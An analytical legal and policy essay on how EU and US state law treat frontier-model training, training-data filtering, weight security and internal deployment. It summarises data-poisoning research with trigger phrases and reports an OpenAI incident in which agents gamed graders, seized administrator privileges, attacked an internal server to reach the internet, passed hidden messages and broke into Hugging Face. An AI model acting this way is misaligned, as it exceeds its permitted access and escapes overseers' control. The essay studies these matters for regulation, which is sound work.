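Two papers from 2026 extend this work. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Their largest filtered model was about as weak at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied behaviour instead of knowledge. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well cut their measure of misaligned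 behaviour from 45 to 9 percent, and some of the effect remained after post-training. So the choice of data can affect what a model tends to do as well as what it knows, which is the kind of effect in the Code's example.

All these models are small by frontier standards. By the usual approximation, Heron's pretraining takes about 3,000 times as much compute as that of one of the *Deep Ignorance* models. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its data. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests otherwise, but it may not continue up to Heron's scale.

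Filtering also has limits that don't depend on size. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Most commercial models can now search the web, so they may look up what their developers removed. More training can also restore the knowledge. The attack used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the pretraining data, and a well-funded group could use far more.

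The harm to legitimate users is harder to measure. A model that keeps its unrelated abilities may still be less useful to a vaccine researcher, whose work is closely related to the removed material. The method also seems best suited to risks that depend on specialised facts. Skill at cyberattacks comes largely from ordinary programming, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

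Data also matters because someone can plant documents in it to corrupt a model, which is called poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. As few as 250 of these documents were enough to implant the link at every model size, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, they made up about 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. This is evidence against the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. However, gibberish is harmless, and the experiment doesn't establish that a few hundred documents could teach a frontier model to sabotage code.

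It also shows that a percentage limit can do little against a deliberate attack. The largest model's 260 billion tokens would fill about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of those are poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 0.4 percent chance of including any. Software that scanned a tenth of the data would cover about 25 of the poisoned documents, but it would still have to recognise them as poisoned.

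### Could a law require filtering?

A legislator who wanted to require filtering would first have to specify what developers should remove. A precise public list of dangerous papers would help anyone planning an attack find them. A vague category such as "information useful for biological weapons" could cover much of microbiology, and cautious companies might delete far too much. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening beneficial biomedical skills.

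Opponents can add that filtering is only one of several safeguards. A company that offers Heron only through its own servers can screen prompts and block dangerous answers, and may reasonably want the model to understand pathogens well enough to recognise a bad request. Filtering methods are also changing quickly. A law written in 2025 might have required developers to filter whole documents, but a few months later Rathi and Radford reported better results from filtering individual tokens. The American Enterprise Institute's general case against prescriptive rules is most persuasive here.

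The case for requiring developers to filter training data is that they can't easily add filtering after pretraining, and that it still works after the weights leave the company's control, when prompt screening no longer helps. Filtering also added little compute in *Deep Ignorance*. To check compliance, regulators could keep a confidential set of hazardous and harmless documents, run a company's filter on it, and record how much of each kind the filter removed. The law then wouldn't have to publish a list of what to filter, and regulators could update the set without amending the law.

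A duty to assess training data for dangerous knowledge, and to justify leaving it in, looks easier to defend than a fixed removal quota. A quota would probably be a mistake, since the tests so far involve small models and provide little evidence of how much removing data would hinder working biologists. Under a duty to assess, a company could still argue that its other safeguards are enough. The duty would have to apply before pretraining, when the company can still easily change the data mixture.

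## What must a developer do while a model is being trained?

In Europe, the developer of a model like Heron must assess the model's risks from the start of pretraining and protect its weights from theft. The laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require a large developer to describe how it approaches these matters and then to follow that description. None of these laws specifies how to train a model, for example which behaviour to reward or which practice tasks to set.

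The EU rules contain many duties to evaluate a model during training but hardly any duties about how to train it. An evaluation duty might require Heron's maker to pause halfway through pretraining and test whether the model can write working cyberattacks. A training duty might require the company to remove practice tasks that the model can pass only by cheating.

### Testing during pretraining

The European Commission says that the continuous assessment of systemic risk may combine ongoing measures with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Commission's Code of Practice, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. If the results are worrying, the company must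 test more widely or more deeply, or carry out the full risk assessment otherwise due before release.

An automated set of questions is enough for these evaluations. They don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing, which include independent evaluators and a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do. This is reasonable, since a company could hardly pause a large training run for weeks at every trigger point. But a half-trained model is poor at following instructions, so it may fail a test of a skill that a little fine-tuning would bring out. The Code partly deals with this by requiring a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model and for improvements after the test.

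Suppose Heron's maker decides to test at 10^25 operations and again each time the total doubles. It would test on about days 14, 28 and 56 of pretraining, then at 8 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the way through reinforcement learning. The next test would be due at 1.6 × 10^26 operations, but Heron's training ends at 1.07 × 10^26. Most of reinforcement learning would therefore happen after the last test, even though that is when Heron learns to carry out long tasks on its own. The company could easily add a trigger point during that stage. The Code requires it to justify its choice of trigger points but sets no minimum number.

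A company writes its trigger points into its safety framework, which it must finish within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. If Heron is the company's first model of this kind and it notifies the Commission on day 4, the framework is due by day 32. By then the company will have finished about a third of pretraining and used more than twice the EU's compute threshold. The company must already assess risk during those four weeks, but it may not yet have written down when it will test.

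Signatories to the Code may continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Code lists three responses to unacceptable risks: keeping the model off the market or restricting it, adding safeguards, and assessing the risks again. The list doesn't mention pausing training, but the company must make the risks acceptable "prior to proceeding", which most naturally means that it must pause training until then. The risk tiers that a company sets for this judgement must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached.

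### Protecting the weights

The Code requires each signatory to set a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences must stop. These attackers must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the European Commission's chapter defines as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the company. Insiders can be AI models as well as employees, so Heron's maker also has to guard against Heron copying its own weights out of the company.

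The company must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, set up alerts for copying to other devices, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. It must also run background checks on people with access and isolate the model in "sandboxes", closed computing environments that limit what its code can reach. The company can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose, and can phase them in as the model becomes more capable.

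The €1 million figure is low compared with the value of the weights. Heron's pretraining uses about 17,000 chips for 100 days, or 41 million chip-hours, which would cost about $80 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A foreign government or a rich competitor could sensibly spend far more than €1 million to steal the weights. Signatories must also plan for any other attackers they expect, which could include governments, but each company decides which attackers to expect.

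The security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. For this comparison, the Code counts each version of a model separately, so an early copy of Heron that is still weaker than the best downloadable model seems to be exempt. The exemption makes some sense, because a thief would gain little that isn't already free. But it means the security duties begin partway through pretraining, and probably only the company's own tests can show when.

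The private technical record that *Annex XI* requires also covers the training process, including the methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the compute, time and energy used. The European Commission expects a record for each model that a company places on the market, so a company might argue that it doesn't need to have the record ready during training.

### What American law asks during pretraining

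California has no equivalent of the Code's trigger points. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which is part of SB 53, requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer. This covers training, since the weights have not been released at that stage. But the section sets no minimum standard like the Code's team of ten professionals, so Heron's maker could meet the requirement by describing much weaker security than the Code requires.

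The framework must also cover the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The law doesn't list starting or continuing a training run among the decisions that require this review.

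A company can still bind itself through its framework, for example by promising to test Heron each time its compute doubles. From 2028, the annual audit in Illinois could reveal a missed test. METR reports that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, and that the audit report must explain any material deviations from the law's framework requirements. This gives companies a reason to keep such promises, but also to avoid making them. Because the audit is annual, the auditor may not discover a skipped test until customers have been using Heron for months.

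The US federal government once required more information about training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed companies to report planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the training process and the model weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

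In Europe, companies must run tests and secure the weights during pretraining, so this stage reaches "act" on the five levels of coverage. In the American states it reaches only "describe", unless a company's own framework commits it to more.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

The EU's evaluation and security duties continue through post-training, which is part of the same lifecycle. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a training environment, often a simulated computer with tools, and a grader scores the result. If the model cheats and the grader gives it a high score, the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

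OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the training of an unreleased frontier research model had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI reviewed that training while investigating why its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, during internal tests in July. The research model was mainly responsible for the break-in.

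OpenAI's technical report describes a task in which an agent had to recreate a software library. The agent could send inputs to the original and see the outputs, but wasn't supposed to see the code. It found a flaw in the setup, got access to the original program and copied it into its answer, which earned a reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. This also earned a reward.

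OpenAI set some impossible tasks by accident. In May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. After trying for a long time, it attacked an internal server that supplied software packages, to try to reach the internet. OpenAI says it is difficult in such large training runs to make sure that the model can solve every problem in the intended way.

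This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI concludes only that the faulty rewards "may have contributed" to what the model did later. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the company searched old training records using monitors it had improved, with hindsight, to find exactly this behaviour. A rising rate is also weaker evidence than an experiment that trained the same model without the faulty rewards. Staff from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the break-in at OpenAI's offices, but METR and Redwood Research (2026) did not cover the earlier training incidents, so the account of what happened in training rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

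### Do any rules cover rewards and training environments?

No measure in the Code calls for a company to check what its graders reward. The closest provision is a list of possible sources of risk in the European Commission's chapter, which includes a model's tendency to disregard the law, seek power and collude with other models. Signatories consider these when they identify risks. A good evaluation might reveal that a model cheats, but only after training has rewarded the cheating.

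The Code's sandbox requirement applies to training environments, but it is meant to stop a model from copying its own weights out. OpenAI's agents already worked in sandboxes and got around them through the package server, which the company had provided for installing software.

*Annex XI* requires the technical record to state "what the model is designed to optimise for". For models with systemic risk, the record must also describe in detail any fine-tuning and alignment work (training a model to behave as its developers intend). These are the most direct references to post-training methods in the EU rules. But a description of the design wouldn't have revealed the fault in the software library task, which lay in what the grader rewarded in practice. OpenAI could truthfully have written that it designed the model to produce correct solutions.

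American state law covers reward design and training environments even less. SB 53 doesn't require a company's framework to address them, though the company could mention them when it describes how it reduces catastrophic risk.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which don't refuse requests, because they are more useful for research. Neither the Code nor the state laws forbid companies from making these versions. Under the Code, a company assessing a model's risks must count them as part of the model and, where appropriate, give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The security duties for unreleased weights also apply to helpful-only versions.

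A ban on helpful-only versions would probably do more harm than good. Evaluators need to know what Heron could do if someone got past its refusals, and they can't find that out from a version that refuses their questions. Rules on where a company may run a helpful-only version and who may use it are more useful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do without them.

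In Europe, requirements for evaluation and security during post-training reach the "act" level, while those for training methods reach only "describe". In the American states, a company must describe its security and its approach to assessing risk, but the level for training methods is "none".

### Could a law regulate training methods?

A legislature would have trouble deciding which training methods to require, because training can have effects that developers didn't intend. For example, OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool found other ways to exchange messages, and OpenAI believes this behaviour developed from the approved collaboration.

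A law that prescribed a training method could therefore have unforeseen harmful side effects. But if a regulator relied only on evaluation and published a fixed test, a company could train Heron on similar cases and pass the test without making the model much safer in other situations. The regulator would need tests that the company hadn't seen.

A narrower duty looks more practical. A law could require a company to review a sample of the attempts that earned high rewards, record how often the model had cheated, and correct the tasks or graders responsible. The company would still choose its own training methods. OpenAI has adopted a similar policy, which now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained with reinforcement learning and tools. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting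 a broken task or stopping safely.

There are two good objections to such a duty. The first is that reviewers would disagree about what counts as cheating because, as OpenAI points out, an agent that finds a hidden shortcut is sometimes doing what its developers want. The second is that a company might penalise every case it found, which might teach the model to hide its cheating. The Code recognises a similar problem. It suggests that a signatory describing the limits of its safeguards could mention that training on bad behaviour can make later cases harder to identify. Both objections apply more to a rule that sets a maximum rate of cheating than to one that requires companies to look for cheating and record it.

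### Who sees the results before release?

Outsiders routinely receive very little information about a model while the company is training it. The Commission gets an estimate of Heron's compute and, later, the company's plans for testing. Most of the test results arrive around the time of release.

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it | What it contains about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute notification | Within two weeks of the company knowing that the model will pass the threshold | European Commission | The compute estimate and how the company made it |
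| EU safety framework | Within five business days of the company approving it | AI Office | Trigger points, risk tiers, and forecasts of when a model will reach a higher tier |
| EU technical documentation | On request | AI Office | Training methods, design choices, alignment and fine-tuning |
| EU Model Report | Normally by the time the model reaches the EU market | AI Office | Relevant test results, how the company developed the model, and why it went ahead |
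| State transparency report | By release | The public | Summaries of the risk assessments in the company's framework |

The AI Office may get some earlier warning from the Model Report on the company's previous model. The European Commission's chapter requires that report to outline the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ from its current ones. If Heron's maker released a model shortly before it began pretraining Heron, officials could read a general description of Heron in advance, but they would have no test results.

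The European Commission also encourages informal cooperation during training, and it can now formally demand information. Companies that haven't signed the Code may receive more of these demands, because officials know less about how they comply. But officials need a reason to ask about a particular training run, and even a company's leaders may not know that anything is wrong. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was exchanging messages through the package server and that there had been unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the server's failure in early July still didn't recognise the significance of those messages. A Model Report would probably not have alerted the AI Office either, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

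## Does the EU AI Act cover models used only inside the company?

The EU AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers a model that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but in Europe the answer depends on definitions that come largely from product-safety law. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, makes the fullest case for coverage, but even its revised 2026 version calls the question open.

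Because Heron's maker plans to put the model on the European market, the Commission expects it to assess Heron's risks from the start of pretraining, including during any months when only staff use the model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. If Heron's maker trained a stronger model only for its own staff, with no release planned, it could argue that the Act never applied to that model.

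### The case for coverage

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system into service in the Union, wherever the company is based (Article 2). Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A coding assistant that Heron's maker builds for its engineers in Dublin seems to fit this definition. The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between users inside and outside the company, and the provider decides the intended purpose, which can be internal work.

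Article 2(1)(b) also covers "deployers" in the Union, meaning organisations that use a system under their own authority. A company whose European staff use its assistant could therefore be both provider and deployer. Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the EU if people in the Union use the system's output. In Pistillo's example, a foreign developer runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff, who use them in their work.

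These arguments all concern the system, which is the model plus its interface, tools and permissions. Covering only the system wouldn't achieve much, because the Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and assisting with coding isn't obviously one of them. The duties that matter most here, such as evaluating the model and protecting its weights, apply to providers of general-purpose models. Supporters of coverage therefore also need an argument that the Act covers the model.

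One argument that the Act covers internal models relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). It says that if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo finds this the more persuasive of two arguments for covering internal models. It would cover most serious internal use, since a model can't run an experiment or edit a company's code until someone connects it to other software.

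The other way is to read the Act's phrase "in the course of a commercial activity" broadly, so that internal use itself counts as supplying the market. Pistillo points out that the Commission's guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and that a 2023 regulation on deforestation extends a similar phrase to goods a trader uses in its own business. On this reading, a company can place a model on the market by supplying it to itself. Pistillo doubts that this fits the natural meaning of the words, and concedes that it would leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Those doubts seem justified, because legislators are unlikely to have defined both terms if they wanted them to mean nearly the same thing.

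The law's purpose is also an argument for covering general-purpose models used internally. If the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it could apply to a narrow internal tool while its model duties did not apply to the company's most capable model. That would be odd for a law concerned with systemic risk. Pistillo acknowledges that the difference may exist because the Act regulates general-purpose models more lightly than systems anyway.

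### The case against

The simplest objection is the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which refers to placing AI systems on the market or putting them into service, but only to placing general-purpose models on the market. A court could easily conclude that legislators left out "putting into service" for models on purpose, especially since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo suggests, more speculatively, that legislators may have thought the phrase unnecessary because Recital 97 already dealt with internal systems.

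But a recital can only help a court interpret an article; it can't override one. Pistillo relies on this principle when discussing Recital 109, which seems to offer a wider research exemption than the articles do. The same principle could weaken the case for coverage, because the sentence that treats an integrated model as placed on the market is also only in a recital, Recital 97. Heron's maker could argue that Article 2(1)(a) requires an actual supply to the market and that a recital can't replace that requirement. The Commission's best answer would be that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means and so doesn't conflict with the article.

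Recital 97 also makes an exception to the model duties when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The law firm Weil relies on this exception when it answers "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act applies to a model used only internally.

The exception applies only if a company meets both conditions. If it uses an internal model to decide which employees to dismiss, the exception doesn't apply, because the model affects people's rights. Weil accepts this and adds that a company whose internal model is essential to its product is a provider under the Act, even if nobody outside the company uses the model.

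The European Commission applies almost the same test. It counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo cites the Commission's inclusion of internal processes as support for the broad reading of "placing on the market", but because of these conditions, it supports only part of that reading. Weil and the Commission would probably agree about most ordinary companies, and they differ mainly in whether they present coverage or exclusion as the normal case.

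Right after the exception for internal processes, Recital 97 says that general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. This could mean that the exception is unavailable to such models. It could also mean that the obligations always apply once a model is on the market, which doesn't help decide whether an internal model is there. The first reading gives the sentence more effect and fits the recital's stated reason, the serious harm these models could cause. But the exception itself applies "in any case", which is just as absolute. The Commission's short account of its test doesn't mention a special rule for systemic-risk models.

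### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.

Companies could use the exemption in Article 2(8) very broadly if it covered everything they do before a public release. Pistillo argues that it ends when internal deployment begins, because a company that gives a system to its staff for real work has already put it into service. Recital 25 partly supports this reading, since it says that product-oriented research is outside the Act only until the resulting system or model is put into service or placed on the market. But the recital doesn't settle the main dispute, which is whether internal use counts as either of these.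 If it doesn't, the exemption continues during internal use.

It's also unclear how much development work Article 2(8) exempts. Pistillo says the exemption could cover planning, pretraining and post-training, or only some of these. The broadest reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that duties for models intended for the market begin with the large pretraining run. A company relying on that reading would have to challenge the Commission's approach to Heron as well as to the company's internal models.

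The scope of Article 2(6) depends on what counts as "scientific" research, which the Act contrasts with "product-oriented" research without defining either. Pistillo looks to a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot or full-scale plant. Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose.

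The scale test doesn't transfer well. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific, and that the EU's data protection law doesn't mention scale when it describes scientific research. That law also counts applied and privately funded research as scientific, which would favor AI companies. Purpose seems a better guide, but it can change. A new way of training models may begin as a theoretical result and become part of the company's next product a few months later.

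### Three internal models

Suppose Heron's maker has three models it never intends to release, each trained with more than 10^25 operations. The first writes code for the company's products, the second designs and runs experiments to improve future models, and the third was built only for a study of deception. Assume for now that some of the staff using them work in the EU.

| Internal model | Scientific research exemption | Exception for purely internal processes | Likely result |
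|---|---|---|---|
| Writes product code | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply if the product depends on the model | Probably covered |
| Runs AI research experiments | Doesn't apply if the research is for products | May apply, unless systemic-risk models can't use it | Disputed |
| Takes part in one safety study | Probably applies | Not needed | Probably outside |

The coding model is the easiest of the three to bring within the Act. Its engineers use it for real work, so on Pistillo's reading the exemption for earlier research and testing has ended, and it wasn't built for scientific research. The remaining question is whether it's essential to the product. The company can reasonably say that its engineers would manage without the model if it writes a tenth of the code, but that claim is hard to believe if it writes nearly all the code and most of the engineers only review its work. Between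 these cases, officials would need to know how the company works, and might ask how long it could maintain the product without the model.

The research model is a harder case, and the kind that worries Apollo most. The scientific exemption probably doesn't apply to it. Pistillo classes better use of chips and new reinforcement learning methods that fix weaknesses in current systems as product-oriented research, and these are the sort of improvements a commercial developer wants. The exemption also requires scientific research to be the model's "sole" purpose, and a general model that also writes product code or drafts contracts has more than one.

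The exception for purely internal processes gives the company a better defence. Customers can already use Heron, so the company can argue that a model used to develop Heron's successor isn't essential to any product it now provides. The experiments also don't obviously affect anyone's rights. A regulator could reply that a frontier developer's business depends on regularly producing better models, and that the successor is itself a product. That reply would be stronger once the company relied on the research model to train a successor it had scheduled for release. Otherwise the regulator would have to rely on the word "always", and a court could rule for either side.

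If only staff in San Francisco can use the research model, Recital 97 may no longer bring it under the Act, because the definition of putting into service requires own use "in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) could still cover the system if European staff used its output, but using the output doesn't amount to putting the system into service in Europe. Pistillo says it remains unclear how "in the Union" will be interpreted. On a literal reading, the company could avoid the model duties by blocking access from its Dublin office, without making the model safer.

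Models trained for study are the most likely to qualify for an exemption. Researchers sometimes train a "model organism", a model with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden goal, to test whether safety methods can detect or remove the flaw. Pistillo gives model organisms as an example of scientific research, along with models that researchers train to understand the computations inside them. Neither kind is directly meant to improve a product.

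The answer is less certain if the researchers start from a copy of Heron. They would have built the study system for science, but the company developed Heron for sale. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo notes that the "or" might mean the exemption applies if either one qualifies. That seems too generous when the underlying model is commercial, because a company could then attach a scientific tool to any model and claim the exemption. A sensible court might exempt the altered copy and the study but leave Heron's other uses within the Act.

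Publishing the study model could also end the exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who share their work on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face may come under the Act, even though it is meant not to interfere with science. This matters to safety researchers because they often want others to repeat their experiments. A company could have fewer legal duties if it kept a deliberately deceptive model secret than if it let outside researchers examine it.

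### The Commission's position after Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made the Act's coverage of internal models a practical question. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the attack involved agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased research model.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank cep, reads the law in OpenAI's favour, pointing out that the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and Article 2(8) expressly excludes research and testing before market placement. But Article 2(8) doesn't exclude testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI meant to run the test in isolation, but its agents attacked a real company's computers. The phrase more naturally describes a test planned for real-world conditions than one that reaches them by accident. Still, it would be strange if a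 careful field trial lost the exclusion while a dangerous test that the company failed to contain kept it.

Two articles on Lawfare, a site about law and security, take a different view from cep. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume that in-house models are outside the Act. Andrš says the question matters especially for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, because this often happens through internal deployment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and if that model was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties for it whatever the status of the research model. A break-in by an unreleased model alone would be a much better test of whether the Act covers internal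 use.

The Commission hasn't adopted a general rule. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. That leaves more room for coverage than Weil's "Generally, no". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's answer "is not enough for legal certainty" and that the law would need updating if the exemption were as broad as some fear. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, argued that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

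OpenAI's dealings with the AI Office don't settle the question either. Bastians and Herbosch report that the company told the office about the Hugging Face break-in, but a company can tell a regulator more than the law requires. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a report about a separate incident and notes that nobody has said which obligation OpenAI filed it under. Legislators could have clarified the text when they amended Article 2 in July 2026, but they left paragraphs 1, 6 and 8 unchanged.

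### What coverage would change

If internal use counted as market placement, Heron's maker could no longer avoid notifying the Commission about the research model by saying it had no plans to sell the model. Notification may be the most useful consequence of coverage, because officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists.

The company would also have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and protect its weights. Under the Code of Practice, the rule that signatories go ahead only if the risks are acceptable also covers using a model, and the glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. Pistillo points out that the company would also have to evaluate whether the model can automate AI research, which the Code lists as a source of systemic risk. Internal use would then reach the "act" level of coverage. For a model wholly outside the Act, the EU level is "none".

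The AI Office might still learn little about the research model, because the company's safety framework doesn't have to include the model's test results. Those results belong in the Model Report, so when the AI Office sees them depends largely on the date of market placement.

If the Commission decided that the research model was placed on the market on the day staff first used it for real work, the Model Report would normally be due by then, and officials could read it before the model had run many experiments. Companies could fairly object, because staff often start with small trials of an unfinished model, and engineers might wait weeks to try something harmless if each new use required a full report. It could also be hard to identify the day testing became work, because a researcher may ask a model to fix a bug partly to find out whether it can.

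If market placement meant only an ordinary release, the report on a model like Heron would come after its internal use. The report would have to describe that use, including any work on developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But if staff had used Heron for six months, it might already have helped design its successor. Six months may be longer than usual, since a METR study that Pistillo cites found that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Even in two months, though, a model working day and night could run many experiments.

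For a model the company never releases, no such report would be due. The AI Office would have only the safety framework, which the company might have written with its commercial models in mind, and whatever information officials thought to request. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by stating in its guidelines when regular internal work counts as placing a model on the market. Companies could still challenge that interpretation in court, but they would know which date the Commission intended to enforce.

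## What do California, New York and Illinois require for internal use?

All three states require a large developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, to follow that description, and to send officials regular summaries of its risk assessments. Unlike the EU AI Act, their laws explicitly cover internal use, so coverage doesn't depend on whether giving a model to staff counts as placing it on the market. None of the three laws requires a model to pass a test before staff start using it.

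### What California requires

SB 53 mentions internal use in two of the ten topics that a safety framework must address. The first is how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. For example, if Heron's maker relies on logs of everything Heron does on company servers, the framework could explain how staff would notice if Heron deleted or faked those logs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, links this provision to growing concern that advanced systems could evade their controls. The second is how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

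The text that AGORA reproduces defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The July break-in at Hugging Face is relevant even if it caused less harm than this, because a careful assessor would ask whether similar behaviour could foreseeably cause harm on that scale another time.

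The definition leaves out some of what worries Stix and colleagues about internal use. If Heron obediently helped its maker design a much stronger successor, and the company gained a great deal of power as a result, nothing on the statute's list would have happened. The company would have to consider that research only if it could foreseeably lead to one of the listed disasters.

The internal-use duties also apply only to large developers, which must meet a revenue test, so a laboratory with no products might not owe California a framework or summaries, however much its staff relied on its models. This is odd, because such a company is the most likely to use its models only internally. But the test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company could bring such a laboratory within the law.

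It's also unclear whether the duties cover an unfinished model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and Heron passes that threshold only about four-fifths of the way through reinforcement learning. If staff start using Heron for real work before then, the company could argue that Heron isn't yet a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun to train "a frontier model", which suggests that a model can be one before its training ends.

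### When is internal use "extensive"?

SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out, or specify whether to measure it by users, hours or the company's reliance on the results. The word matters because it determines when the review of risks and safeguards should take place. Unlike a release, which has a date, internal use can spread from a few engineers to the whole company without a formal decision.

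Suppose Heron's maker uses Heron in three ways. In a pilot, 20 staff each use it for three hours a day. Across the company, 4,000 engineers each use it as a coding agent for three hours a day. Two researchers leave 500 copies running experiments day and night, and read the results each morning.

| Use of Heron | Staff | Hours of model use a day | Is it "extensive"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | 60 | Probably not |
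| Company-wide coding agent | 4,000 | 12,000 | Almost certainly |
| Unattended experiments | 2 | 12,000 | Yes by hours, no by number of staff |

The pilot could still be dangerous if the 20 staff gave Heron access to the company's most sensitive systems. Use of the coding agent is extensive on any sensible reading, but if the agent spread team by team, the company might struggle to say when its use became extensive.

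A company would probably struggle to argue that the experiments can't be extensive use because they involve only two users. The statute refers to how the company uses the model and doesn't mention the number of users. A model also has the best opportunity to get around oversight when it works unattended. Still, the statute would give a court little guidance.

The word "extensive" appears only in the topic on reviews, so Kwon and Casper overstate its importance when they describe "extensive" use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. The topic on managing risk from internal use and the duty to send summaries have no such threshold, so both can cover even the 20-person pilot. The pilot probably doesn't need a review before it starts.

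A company can also define "extensively" itself. If Heron's maker writes in its framework that use becomes extensive when more than 500 employees have access, it has to follow that rule, but the rule would not cover the unattended experiments. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update several definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but "extensively" isn't among them.

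### How New York and Illinois differ

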